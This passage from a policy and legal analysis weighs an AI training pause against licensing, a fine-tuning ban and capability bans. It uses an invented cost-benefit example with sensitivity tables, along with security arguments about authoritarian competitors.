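The next lighter measure after a pause is a rule like Amodei's, under which nobody may train a larger model without first showing that its safeguards are adequate. At first, a pause and this rule would stop the same training runs, because no authority could yet judge an application. A pause is therefore easy to defend while the state recruits evaluators. Once the authority can assess one developer, a pause also stops companies that could have qualified, and the legislature has to explain why case-by-case approval would be less safe.

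The American version's ban on modifying or fine-tuning covered systems would fail much sooner. Read literally, it would stop a developer from retraining an existing model to repair a newly discovered flaw, so it could make the public less safe. It would also stop a hospital from adapting a large model to its own records. A ban that exempted repairs and supervised fine-tuning would protect people at least as well with a lighter burden.

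### Weighing the pause

#### How likely and how severe is the harm?

According to Scripps News, Altman told the Security Council that it doesn't matter whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, because neither is remotely acceptable. Either figure may justify doing something, but a court that has to choose between a pause and licensing cannot ignore the difference between the two figures.

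Suppose that, without new rules, the training runs a pause would cover have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 100,000 lives. On the earlier forecasts, licensing would cut that risk by 70 per cent on average and the pause by 75.5 per cent. The pause would save 5.5 per cent of 100,000, or 5,500, more expected lives than licensing. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, the figure would be 550, and if it were 10 per cent, 55,000.

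When people give a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, they usually mean the risk over the whole future of AI, and a one-year pause affects only some of that risk. If the same companies train the same models a year later with the same safeguards, the pause has postponed the danger without reducing it. The legislature should therefore count only the danger that would be removed by better safeguards developed during the pause, plus some value for the extra year of safety.

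Appeals to severity are open to abuse, because anyone can make a restriction look proportionate by assuming enough deaths. A court should ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen and how many people it could affect.

#### What would people lose?

OpenAI says AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. These benefits are real, but most come from models that would stay in use during a pause. As Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". Opponents of a pause should count only the benefits that the next, larger models would add, and they need evidence for those too.

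Suppose those models would lead to medicines that save 20,000 lives a year, and that the pause would delay them nine months longer than licensing. The extra delay would lead to 15,000 deaths. The pause would save only 5,500 lives, so it would fail the test. It would save more lives than it lost if the chance of catastrophe were above about 2.7 per cent, since 0.027 × 10 million × 0.055 is roughly 15,000.

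German judges might object to weighing lives lost against lives saved. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. But that law allowed the state to kill innocent passengers deliberately. A pause is more like the approval of medicines, where regulators accept that a slower procedure will lead to some deaths and prevent others.

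The companies' own delays give some evidence of the commercial cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial". Gupta reports that Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would be disastrous.

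According to A News, OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, and gives this as a reason for common standards. A compulsory pause would remove much of that disadvantage, because rivals under the same law would also have to stop. The burden of a voluntary pause is therefore a poor guide to the burden of a compulsory one. Under a compulsory pause, companies would still lose sales, investment and ground to foreign competitors.

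#### Security

For Amodei's security argument to succeed, an authoritarian state would have to keep developing AI during the pause, overtake the democracies, and do more harm with its lead than the pause prevented. The first condition is quite likely to hold without an agreement. The second depends on how long the pause lasts and how quickly that state can advance with nobody ahead of it to copy. Export controls on chips would slow its progress.

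A pause in the EU alone would pose little security risk, because American companies would continue and Europe would not be handing the lead to an authoritarian state. But it would also prevent very little, because most of the dangerous training would happen elsewhere, and European developers and researchers would still bear the full burden. On the present evidence, an EU pause would probably fail at the balancing stage unless it was short or took effect only when other countries joined. A pause in the United States would prevent more of the dangerous training but pose a greater security risk.

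### The findings that decide each verdict

| Measure | Factual finding | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Fines and periodic audits would come too late for the worst harms | Licensing is necessary | Binding standards are enough |
| Licensing | The authority can decide within months | The burden is moderate | Licensing works like a pause |
| Capability ban | Tests can detect the ability during training | Developers can obey the law | They may break it before they can know |
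| Capability ban | The definition leaves out products already in use | The ban can be proportionate | It probably fails |
| Pause | No authority can yet judge one developer's safeguards | A pause is necessary for now | Case-by-case approval should replace it |
| Pause | The extra protection over licensing outweighs the extra delay | The pause passes | It fails at balancing |

In the invented example, the pause fails by 5,500 lives to 15,000. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

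| Change | Extra lives saved by the pause | Lives lost to extra delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,500 | 15,000 | Fails |
| The chance of catastrophe is 3%, not 1% | 16,500 | 15,000 | Passes |
| Licensing cuts the risk by 50%, not 70% | 25,500 | 15,000 | Passes |
| The extra delay is three months, not nine | 5,500 | 5,000 | Passes |
| The pause cuts the risk by 65%, not 75.5% | −5,000 | 15,000 | Fails |

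A regulator could learn most about the third row, by testing how many dangerous models a licensing authority would miss. The last row might describe a pause that drove training to countries without inspectors. Licensing would then protect people better than the pause, so raising the chance of catastrophe to 3 per cent would only increase the pause's disadvantage, from 5,000 lives to 15,000, before counting the delay.
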